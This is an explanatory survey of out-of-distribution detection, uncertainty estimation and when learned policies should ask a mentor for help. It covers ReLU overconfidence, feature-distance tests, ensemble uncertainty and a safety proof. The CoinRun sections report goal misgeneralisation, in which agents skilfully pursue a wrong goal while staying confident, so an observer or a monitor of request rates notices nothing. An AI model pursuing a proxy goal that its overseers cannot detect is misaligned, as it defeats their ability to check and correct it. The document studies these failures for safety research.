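1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually stay in a single region for good.
3. In that last region, each score changes at a constant rate. The class whose score rises fastest pulls further and further ahead, and softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that tends to 1.

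The only condition is that no two classes have identical linear functions in a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

If there are two classes and one score is 2 higher than the other, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Multiplying the input by five increases the gap to 10 and the confidence to 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or over 99.99%, if the input stays in the same linear region and the constants in the two scores cancel. A system that follows Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 would ask for help with the original input but act alone on the one five times further out.

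Recalibration doesn't solve this. A common method divides all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. Dividing by five would reduce the gap of 10 to 2, but an input 25 times as large as the original would bring it back to 10. Hein and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the outputs can remove the problem, because it comes from the architecture. They also prove that a network whose scores fade with distance from the training examples gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

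They also measured how far out an input has to be before a classifier becomes highly confident. They started with random noise images and multiplied the pixel values until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for the digit classifier, and between 8 and 28 for three others.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and these scaled images exceed it. But when the scaled noise was clipped back to the valid range, the digit classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of it. Many of a robot's inputs, such as forces and speeds, have no comparable limit, or have one far outside the range its teacher demonstrated.

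The same digit classifier was less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images than on digits. Its average confidence was 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on clothing, 49% on greyscale photographs and 46% on noise. Confidence alone ranked clothing below digits 97% of the time. In Mukhoti and colleagues' test, the corresponding figure for the entropy of a similar small network was only 84%. The networks and scores differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Hein and colleagues used only clean digits. An evaluation with no ambiguous examples can make softmax confidence look like a good detector of unfamiliar inputs.

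There are partial remedies. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to raise confidence as much as possible. This cut the digit classifier's average confidence on clothing from 65% to 24%, but on letters, which look more like digits, only from 82% to 75%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score is designed to exceed the others far from the training data. This class needs no examples of unknown inputs, unlike an ordinary "unknown" class. It guarantees that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high far from the data, but boots and letters are not far enough away for that guarantee to apply.

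### Falling back on a constant

The moderate confidence on clothing and photographs is part of a wider pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight data sets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and medical images from another country. The more an input differed from the training data, the closer the output usually came to a constant, which was roughly the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each label in the training set. A digit classifier trained on equal numbers of each digit would drift towards a probability of 10% for every digit, the lowest possible confidence.

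The paper attributes this to how the network processes features. Training images produce features that lie mostly along a few directions, and the later layers respond strongly to those directions and weakly to others. An unfamiliar image tends to produce features in other directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants the network adds at each layer, which together produce roughly the best constant answer.

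This result doesn't contradict that of Hein and colleagues, because the two concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues keep enlarging the input, so its signal eventually overwhelms the constants. Kang and colleagues mostly change the input's pattern and leave its size roughly alone, and their supporting theory assumes inputs of limited size. Hein and colleagues proved a theorem about the limit, while Kang and colleagues found a tendency with known exceptions. The tendency failed for digits deliberately altered to fool the classifier. It also failed in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, when speckled noise was added to the photographs. The age estimates went up, possibly because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

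The constant may also be too confident to trigger a request for help. If 95% of the demonstrations in a driving data set are "stay in lane", a policy that falls back on the label shares would be 95% confident in "stay in lane" in a state unlike any it has seen. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it would not ask for help.

Kang and colleagues show that designers can choose a better fallback. They trained a network to predict the points it would get for each option in a task with ten classes, where naming the right class earns 1 point, naming a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining gets 0. If the system ignored the image, any class it named would be right a tenth of the time and would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved towards these averages and the system abstained more often, although its training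 included no noisy images. An ordinary classifier that picked the most likely class never abstained and scored much lower. Kang and colleagues did not test robot policies, and they say they cannot yet predict when a network will fall back this way.

### Nearest neighbours in learned features

A distance test avoids relying on the network's class scores. Chernova and Veloso measured distance directly between states of a few numbers each. That doesn't work well for pictures, because moving a digit a few pixels to the side changes many pixel values without changing what it is. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply the same idea to features:

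1. Run every training image through the network and store its features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. These were 512 numbers per image in their smaller network and 2,048 in their larger one.
2. Divide each list of features by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Do the same for the new image, and find the distance to its kth nearest training image. They used k = 50 for a data set with ten classes, 200 for one with a hundred and 1,000 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes.
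4. Treat the image as unfamiliar if that distance is above a threshold, usually one that 95% of familiar images stay below.

Without dividing by the length, the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. Division helps because unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, as expected if their signal shrinks as it passes through the network. Suppose two familiar images have feature vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees, which puts them 10 apart. An unfamiliar image with a vector of length 2, at 80 degrees to one of them, is only 9.9 away from it, although its direction is less similar. After rescaling, the distances are 1.0 and 1.3, so the unfamiliar image is farther away.

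The threshold can be set without examples of unfamiliar images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which uses the method, describes finding the kth-neighbour distance for every reference image, sorting the distances, and taking the one at the desired rank as the threshold. With 1,000 reference images and a 5% error rate, the threshold would be the 950th smallest distance.

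Setting the threshold by rank also keeps a single remote demonstration from inflating it, which can happen with Chernova and Veloso's average. For the ten demonstrations on a line, a threshold that 90% of them must meet would be 2 metres with or without the extra demonstration at −20.

A large k makes a robot that learns from a teacher ask many more questions. When the teacher answers a question in a new state, the distance to the nearest demonstration drops to zero, but the distance to the 50th nearest hardly changes. With k = 50, the robot would keep asking in that state until it had about 50 labels there. This keeps it from treating a region as familiar after a single answer, but a robot with only a few hundred demonstrations would need a much smaller k. Sun and colleagues found that the best k fell from 1,000 for all of ImageNet to 10 for a random 1% of it.

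They measured how many unfamiliar images slip through when 95% of familiar ones pass:

| Training data and method | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes), softmax confidence | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 11% |
| ImageNet, softmax confidence | 67% |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 55% |
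| ImageNet, nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 38% |

Contrastive training teaches the network to give images of the same class similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones. On ImageNet, it helped more than switching from confidence to distance did, which suggests that feature quality matters at least as much as the choice of test. Even the best version missed almost two in five unfamiliar images there, including 16% of texture close-ups and 59% of the images in one collection of scenes.

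### When distance stops working

One problem is that distances become more alike as the number of features grows. In three dimensions, two random unit vectors are on average 1.33 apart, on a scale from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.47. In 512 dimensions, the average is 1.41 and the standard deviation is only 0.03.

In the theory behind Sun and colleagues' method, the distance to the kth nearest neighbour with m features is proportional to the (m − 1)th root of the ratio of k to the local density of training examples. If one region has a thousandth of the density of another, the distance there is about 32 times as large with three features, but only 1.4% larger with 512. A distance threshold would have to be extremely precise to detect a 1.4% difference.

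The method works as well as it does because real features don't fill all the available dimensions. Kang and colleagues found that the features of training images lie mostly in a much smaller subspace, where distances still vary. Adding sensors or features to a robot's state can therefore weaken a distance test, unless the new values are closely related to the old ones or the network learns to ignore the irrelevant ones.

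Ignoring information causes the opposite problem, known as feature collapse. A classifier only has to keep what separates its training classes. For example, a network might distinguish 0 from 1 by the amount of ink in the middle of the image. A shoe with as much ink there as a typical 1 then gets the same feature as a 1, so its distance from the training data is zero. No distance threshold can tell the shoe from a 1, because the network has discarded the information that distinguishes them.

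This explains the poor density results for LeNet and VGG-16. Both networks classified digits well enough, but gave some clothing the same features as digits. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues wanted distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between images:

lower constant × image distance ≤ feature distance ≤ upper constant × image distance

The lower limit stops different images from collapsing together, and the upper limit stops tiny changes to an image from moving its features far. The network uses residual connections to encourage the lower limit, so each block of layers adds to its input instead of replacing it. For the upper limit, it uses spectral normalisation, which restricts how much any layer can stretch its input. The residual connections seemed to matter more in a test on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Density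 ranked the images correctly 89% of the time in VGG-16, which has no residual connections, 96% in a residual network, and 98% in a residual network with spectral normalisation.

The 99.9% for clothing against digits is also close to a best case. Mukhoti and colleagues tried their method on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes, chosen because they fool classifiers. Density scored 59% with one residual network and 63% with a larger one, which is better than softmax entropy's score of about 50% but not much better than guessing.

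Even with perfect features, distance has a further limit, because an input can be new without being far away. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether they could recognise red ones. A red wine was farther than a white one from its ten nearest training wines 98% of the time. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data by another measure of distance, the figure fell to 57%. A fall was inevitable, because this matching removed most of the information that distance uses. But the red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on both colours could tell red from white 95% of the time. Among methods trained on white wine alone, ensemble disagreement did best,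 at 67%.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

Ensembles offer another way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, with no distances involved. The usual calculation starts from the entropies mentioned earlier:

total uncertainty = entropy of the members' averaged prediction

aleatoric part = average entropy of the individual members

epistemic part = total − aleatoric

If two models each give 50% to "left" and 50% to "right", the total uncertainty is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 100% to "left" and the other gives 100% to "right", the average is still 50–50 and the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic. The first case looks like an ambiguous state and the second like an unfamiliar one.

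Whether this separation works on real networks is disputed. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites an ensemble trained on ImageNet whose aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also describes experiments in which the two kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and also at predicting disagreement among human labellers. If these results hold, the two estimates measure the same thing.

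*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the problem is arithmetic, because a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four of five models are certain of "left" and the fifth gives "right" a 10% chance. The total uncertainty is 0.098, of which 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 epistemic. The paper proves that, for two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic part. So when all the models are confident, the formula has to attribute most of the remaining uncertainty to ambiguity, even if the real cause is a lack of data. This limit applies when the aleatoric part is below ln 2 divided by the number of models, or 0.14 for an ensemble of five.

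Larger networks tend to be more confident, which pushes them into this range. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and the aleatoric part often detected unfamiliar images better. Adding models to the ensemble raised the epistemic share, but each added model requires more computation. The paper doesn't claim that the arithmetic fully explains these results.

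The true quantities may themselves be correlated, so a correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that the estimates have failed. Wizgall and colleagues could check this because they generated the target values for 13 real data sets from known random processes, and so knew the true uncertainties. The two true uncertainties had a rank correlation of 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of functions that fit the data. The two estimates from a standard ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more correlated than the true uncertainties. Other methods did much worse, including one whose two estimates ranked inputs identically.

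Low entanglement did not make the estimates accurate. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, whose target here also included the model's own errors, and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity, was generally easier to estimate. These tests covered only the prediction of numbers, so they don't settle the argument about classifiers, for which the evidence is less encouraging. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which existing estimators did little better than chance when the labels were genuinely ambiguous.

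The more useful evidence for designing help requests comes from testing each score on the task it will be used for. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) reports such a benchmark on ImageNet. The ordinary softmax output of one network was highly competitive with far more elaborate methods at identifying the images a classifier was most likely to get wrong, so that it could abstain on them. Ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from quite different collections. Methods that train a single network to output its own epistemic uncertainty were among the worst at both tasks. An engineer can therefore keep using plain confidence to detect likely mistakes on familiar inputs, but needs another method for unfamiliar ones.

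Much of the dispute concerns attempts to split one set of predictions into two numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues avoid this by taking entropy from the class scores and density from the features. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) goes further and trains a separate part of the network for each estimate. One part predicts the model's reducible errors, and the other predicts how much people's labels conflict. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without making the predictions worse. The method needs data that show where labels conflict, which robot demonstrations seldom do because a teacher rarely acts twice in exactly the same state.

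## CoinRun: a learned habit carried into levels that differ

A classifier that labels a boot as a 7 with high confidence makes one error, but a policy that is confidently wrong keeps acting on its error, and a skilful one can get far in the wrong direction. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging monsters and obstacles.

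The CoinRun agents learned by reinforcement learning, not by imitating a teacher. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn reward. The states an agent met during training take the place of demonstrations, and a new state can be near them or far from them.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agents received the screen as pixels, and their only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach.

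The agents still ran and jumped competently to the far end but generally ignored the coin. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, so another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have helped. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of them, greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins placed anywhere.

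In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. This is a form of over-generalisation in which the policy applies a whole habit, not just one action, where its training no longer justifies doing so.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to identify what the agents had learned. Their training algorithm, PPO, produces a policy and a "critic", which estimates the reward still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, which it had learned to value, but the policy had learned to move right and ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

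More varied training doesn't always fix the problem this easily. In a maze game, agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large area during training. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which the training didn't specify.

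The CoinRun result is no longer recent. The agents were small networks that each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, and the researchers published a remedy along with the problem. The case is still useful because the cause is so clear. More recent work tries to predict such failures. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 ways of training an agent, with over 250 unfamiliar environments for each, and examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will pursue elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about labels. Even if every training label is correct, a model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both are optimal in training but can differ outside it.

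### Why skill makes the failure worse

An agent can also fail in a new situation by losing its skills. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues produce this failure by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. An agent that can no longer play will probably die or get stuck early, and anyone watching will see that something is wrong.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than a lack of capability, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. CoinRun doesn't demonstrate this, since an agent that skips the coin scores zero, just like one that runs into a monster. An incapable agent can also cause very serious accidents if it is driving a car.

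The stronger reason for concern is that a wrong goal is hard to notice. An observer who watched the character before it reached the coin would see nothing wrong, and the character would do well in any number of tests with the coin in its usual place. The researchers' formal definition has the same implication. They tested whether a path through a 20-by-20 grid was better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a fixed set of reactions to the neighbouring squares. The probability that a path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for efficient paths, whether they led to the right square or the wrong one, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers generated these paths to mimic each kind of failure, so the test validates the definition but doesn't measure trained agents. By this measure, though, only the low reward distinguishes a wrong goal from a right one, and nobody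 may be measuring reward after deployment.

### Asking a mentor for the next move

A policy that asks for help when it is unsure might still avoid the problem, if it becomes unsure at the right time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, which stood in for a human mentor, on levels with the coin moved. The first agent then played 1,000 altered levels, and whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that time step.

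Five of the triggers used the agent's confidence: the probability of its preferred action, the raw score behind that probability, the same two measures for the action it actually picked (the policy chooses at random according to its probabilities), and the entropy over all actions. Two more used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector whose network learns to map training observations into the smallest possible sphere. It flags a new observation as unfamiliar if it lands far from the centre. Unlike a nearest-neighbour test, it measures distance to a single central point, so it could miss an unfamiliar observation that lands near the centre. One of these two triggers used the screen image, and the other used features from the penultimate layer of the agent's network.

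The researchers set the thresholds using data from the ordinary levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for instance, the agent asks whenever its confidence is lower than it was on 80% of the time steps in those levels. The researchers could vary the percentile, which let them compare triggers that asked equally often.

| When the agent asks | Reward at the same rate of asking |
|---|---|
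| Low confidence (five versions) | Better than no help, with no significant difference between versions |
| Deep SVDD on the screen image | Barely better than low confidence |
| Deep SVDD on the agent's features | Clearly better than low confidence |
| At random | Clearly better than low confidence, about equal to Deep SVDD |

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues plot how much reward the agent recovered against how often it asked for help, rather than giving a single number. Every confidence trigger improved on the agent's unaided play, even when requests were very rare. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, in its notice of the paper, summarizes the paper's answer as "mostly yes" but notes substantial weaknesses.

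The mentor clearly helped, but calling on it at random, regardless of the state, worked better than using any of the five measures of the agent's confidence to decide when to call.

### Confident at the coin, unsure at the wall

The confidence triggers did badly because the requests came too late. The agent most often asked for help after reaching the far right wall, where the coin used to be. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, whose new position in the middle of the level was the real difference from training.

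Confidence measures how strongly the policy prefers one action to the others, not whether the goal behind the action is right. Training had rewarded moving right in every kind of terrain, so we would expect the policy to prefer that action strongly even beside a misplaced coin. The nearest training examples all agree on the action, as they did for the car at −20 metres in the highway example.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that when the agent reaches the wall, it may realise that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the state is unfamiliar. Reaching that spot ended the level in training, so the policy had hardly any practice at standing next to the wall with no coin there, and no action has a record of success. Either way, the agent has already passed the coin by the time it asks for help.

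On the ordinary levels, a threshold at the 20th percentile leads to requests on 20% of time steps by definition. On the altered levels, the same threshold led to requests on almost exactly 20% of time steps, and the rates at other percentiles matched just as closely. So the agent was about as confident overall in levels where it had the wrong goal as in the levels it had mastered, and an engineer who monitored only the rate of requests would have seen no change.

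Random requests probably did better because some of them came early. If the coin is in view for, say, 20 time steps, an agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of asking at least once during that time, while an agent that makes the same number of requests only at the wall has no chance. A single action from the mentor may not be enough to reach the coin, though, and Trinh and colleagues suggest longer periods of help as future work.

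To find out how good a trigger could be, they also trained two rules directly on the altered levels, with access to the mentor. A designer normally has no such access, so these rules are not practical, but both did far better than every other trigger and even beat the mentor playing alone. The rule that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second rule had learned to ask near ledges, where the altered levels often placed the coin and where the mentor could choose the right jump.

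Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features may not represent the coin at all. If so, no test based on those features could detect that the coin had moved, whatever its threshold. This would be another case of the feature collapse that made some digit classifiers confuse shoes with digits.

The evidence does not conclusively show that the agent was completely blind to the coin. The second rule may have used ledges because they were easier to learn, even if some trace of the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected misplaced coins more often than they would have if the coins had been invisible, and the coin occasionally showed up when the researchers mapped which pixels influenced the critic. *CoinRun* (2023) also found a small advantage for a standard agent, but suggests that it may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. In any case, the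 agent's features carried too little usable information about the coin for any of the tests to find it.

### A benchmark for handing over control

One game with one altered feature could be a special case, so Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for a problem they call Yield and Request Control. A "novice" that has mastered its training tasks faces harder or different ones. At each time step, a separate rule determines whether the novice or an expert acts, including when the novice takes back control. The designer must choose this rule without access to the expert or the new tasks.

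The benchmark's 19 environments are three grid puzzles from MiniGrid, 11 video games from Procgen (the suite that includes CoinRun), and five simulated robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. The new tasks have larger grids, harder levels, or objects with unfamiliar shapes and colours. The new CoinRun levels are harder, but the coin stays in the same place, whereas the mentor experiment moved it.

Each step of expert help reduces the score by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, and α is 0.5, each step of help deducts 0.1 points. Leaving everything to the expert then nets 10 − 5 = 5 points, whereas a novice that earns 9 points with ten well-chosen steps of help nets 8. The benchmark averages results over a range of α values because users will value the expert's time differently.

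The researchers choose thresholds without the expert by running a simulation on the training tasks, in which a deliberately undertrained copy of the novice acts as the novice and the real novice acts as the expert. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule performed best, such as always asking, never asking or deciding by coin toss at every step.

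No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The table shows the clearest results for individual tasks. In it, "best possible" means a rule trained with access to the expert and the new tasks.

| Environment | What changed | Which triggers did best |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door) | Grid grew from 5×5 to 8×8 | Highest raw action score matched the best possible |
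| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | Size grew from 5 to 7 | Deep SVDD on the novice's features and action probabilities, and the margin between its top two actions, came closest |
| Climber (a climbing game) | Easy levels became hard | Confidence rules were statistically level with the best possible |
| CLIPort (five robot-arm tasks) | New object shapes and colours | None came close |

Among the robot-arm tasks, the gap was smallest when the arm had to pack pairs of objects into boxes. The best confidence rule scored 0.73 there, while the weakest version of the specially trained rule scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, the specially trained rules were ahead by at least 21–40%.

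Confidence rules significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. This doesn't show that novelty detection is a poor idea, because Deep SVDD is only one kind of detector and the researchers used its default settings. The paper's appendix also states the rule backwards, with the novice handing over control when its anomaly score is *below* the threshold. If the program worked that way, the novice handed over control in the most ordinary states, and the results would be little evidence about novelty detection.

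Replacing parts of each method with ideal versions was more informative. Perfect knowledge of how a threshold would perform on the new tasks made little difference in most environments, though CoinRun was an exception. Replacing the whole threshold rule with a specially trained network made a large difference in 10 of the 19 environments. Comparing one score with one cut-off seems too simple for many of these tasks. The trained networks also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observation instead of only the novice's features or action probabilities. Like the mentor experiment, this suggests that a policy trained only to act alone doesn't necessarily retain the information needed to judge when it should stop.

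People may not be good judges of this either. The documentation for Duo-AI, a software package for the same problem, notes that an AI agent may not perceive the world as people do, so a situation hard for one may be easy for the other. For the same reason, Danesh and colleagues used a trained program rather than human judgement to estimate the best possible performance.

### Levels that look new and levels that look ordinary

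The two changes to CoinRun pose very different problems for a distance test, because changing the contrast affects the whole picture while misplacing the coin affects a few pixels.

Suppose the screen has 4,096 pixels, each black or white, and an ordinary new level differs from the most similar training image in 400 of them. The Euclidean distance is √400, or 20. If that is the average, Chernova and Veloso's rule would set the threshold at three times that, or 60. Swapping black and white makes the other 3,696 pixels differ instead, so the distance from that image becomes 60.8, just enough to trigger a request. A misplaced coin that changes 30 more pixels gives a distance of √430, or 20.7, which no reasonable threshold would separate from the normal variation between levels.

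Varied training makes it harder to detect unfamiliar states by their distance from the training data. The 100,000 levels had to differ in scenery and obstacles for the agent to become skilful, and that variety makes large distances normal. A distance test on raw images can also raise false alarms, for instance when only the background is new.

When a state looks new, its distance from the training states can prompt a request for help before the agent makes a mistake, though some requests will be unnecessary. Distance helps with a state that looks ordinary only if the measurement gives enough weight to the feature that matters. For example, an engineer could measure the gap between the coin and the end wall. That gap was always close to zero in training, so a coin in the middle of the level would stand out once it came into view. Until then, the screen would contain nothing unusual to measure.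 And an engineer who knew to measure the gap could also have avoided the problem by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels.

Other methods check for a wrongly learned goal without waiting for the agent to reach an unfamiliar state. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can read as a series of if-then rules. In DistShift, a MiniGrid task, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The tree solves this layout, but its rules show that the agent has not learned the general task of reaching the goal. An engineer can therefore spot the problem before deployment if the policy is small enough to read.

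*CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE that keeps learning in the altered levels without receiving any reward there. ACE learned to pursue the coin. Unlike a request for help, this method takes none of a mentor's time, but the agent needs experience of the altered levels before anyone can rely on it there.

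## A proof about asking for help far from known cases

The CoinRun experiments showed how much a mentor helped in particular games. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a general guarantee. Under certain assumptions, an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states becomes almost as safe as its mentor and needs the mentor less and less often. The paper is about catastrophes, meaning irreparable mistakes such as a fatal crash. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of behaviour and learn from the bad outcomes, which doesn't work if the first bad outcome ends the attempt.

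### Payoffs that multiply

The agent acts for T rounds. In each round it receives a state and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs:

overall safety = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

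Small risks matter much more in a product than in an average. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only 37%.

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall safety minus its own. If the mentor would stay safe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as T grows. The mentor need not be perfect, but there is little value in matching a reckless one. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no safe mentor exists.

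The agent never observes its payoffs. Someone who drives home safely learns that there was no crash but doesn't learn that the chance of avoiding one was 0.999. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Borrowing an answer from a similar state

An agent that cannot experiment needs some reason to think that an answer for one state applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in state x, and μ(x, a) the payoff of action a in that state. Then for any two states x and x′,

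|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Using the mentor's answer from x′ in state x is worse than using the mentor's answer for x by at most L times the distance between the two states. Suppose L is 0.001 per metre for the car with ten demonstrations on a line. If the teacher stayed in lane at 17 metres, then staying at 18 metres raises the chance of a crash by at most 0.001 compared with whatever the teacher would do there. Using "left" from 4 metres for a car 20 metres behind, a distance of 24 metres, could raise it by up to 0.024. The action might still be fine, but the guarantee weakens with distance.

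The proof needs some assumption of this kind. If every departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot do this while asking few questions, even when the mentor's policy is otherwise easy to learn.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the state is represented. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the representation would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know the representation or the value of L, only the distance from the current state to certain earlier ones. In practice, this would probably be distance in learned features.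 Feature collapse would then break the assumption, because two states that need different actions could be at distance zero.

### Random questions and distance questions

The designer supplies a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. The agent chooses among them with Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that gives every candidate a weight and reduces the weights of those that turn out wrong. If there are infinitely many candidates, the agent uses a finite set that approximates them. Each round then works as follows:

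1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor, whatever the state. Reduce the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
2. If there is no random question, pick a candidate at random in proportion to its weight and find the action it proposes.
3. Among the stored states where the mentor chose that same action, find the nearest to the present state.
4. If it is farther away than a threshold, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and store the state with the answer. Otherwise, carry out the proposed action.

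The random questions limit the number of wrong actions by shifting the weights towards good candidates. The distance questions limit the loss from each wrong action to L times the threshold. The product of these two limits bounds the regret.

The agent must measure the distance to the nearest state where the mentor chose the action that the policy now proposes. Suppose the mentor answered "left" at 6 metres and "stay" at 12, and the candidate policy now proposes "stay" at 6.5. Chernova and Veloso's distance test would treat the present state as familiar, because the nearest stored state is only half a metre away. But the mentor answered "left" there. By local generalisation, "left" is nearly as safe at 6.5 metres as whatever the mentor would choose, but "stay" could mean driving into the car ahead. The nearest state where the mentor answered "stay" is 5.5 metres away, so with a threshold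 of 1 metre the agent asks for help.

This makes it harder to prove that the questions become rare. If the test ignored actions, the stored states would all be more than one threshold apart, and a bounded space could hold only a limited number of them. In this example, the mentor answers "left" at 6.5 metres, and the agent stores a second "left" half a metre from the first. But two stored states with the same action can be that close only if the proposed action was wrong, and Hedge limits how often that happens.

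### Why some mentors cannot be learned

Plaut and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm whose share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero, there is some mentor for which the regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. This is true even if the agent knows L and all future states in advance.

In the proof, the states are random points on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two actions. The line is divided into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe throughout it. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but slightly risky in the middle, where its payoff has fallen as far as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section gives no information about the next. If there are more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and if there are also fewer sections than rounds,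 it returns to the same sections many times and the small risks add up.

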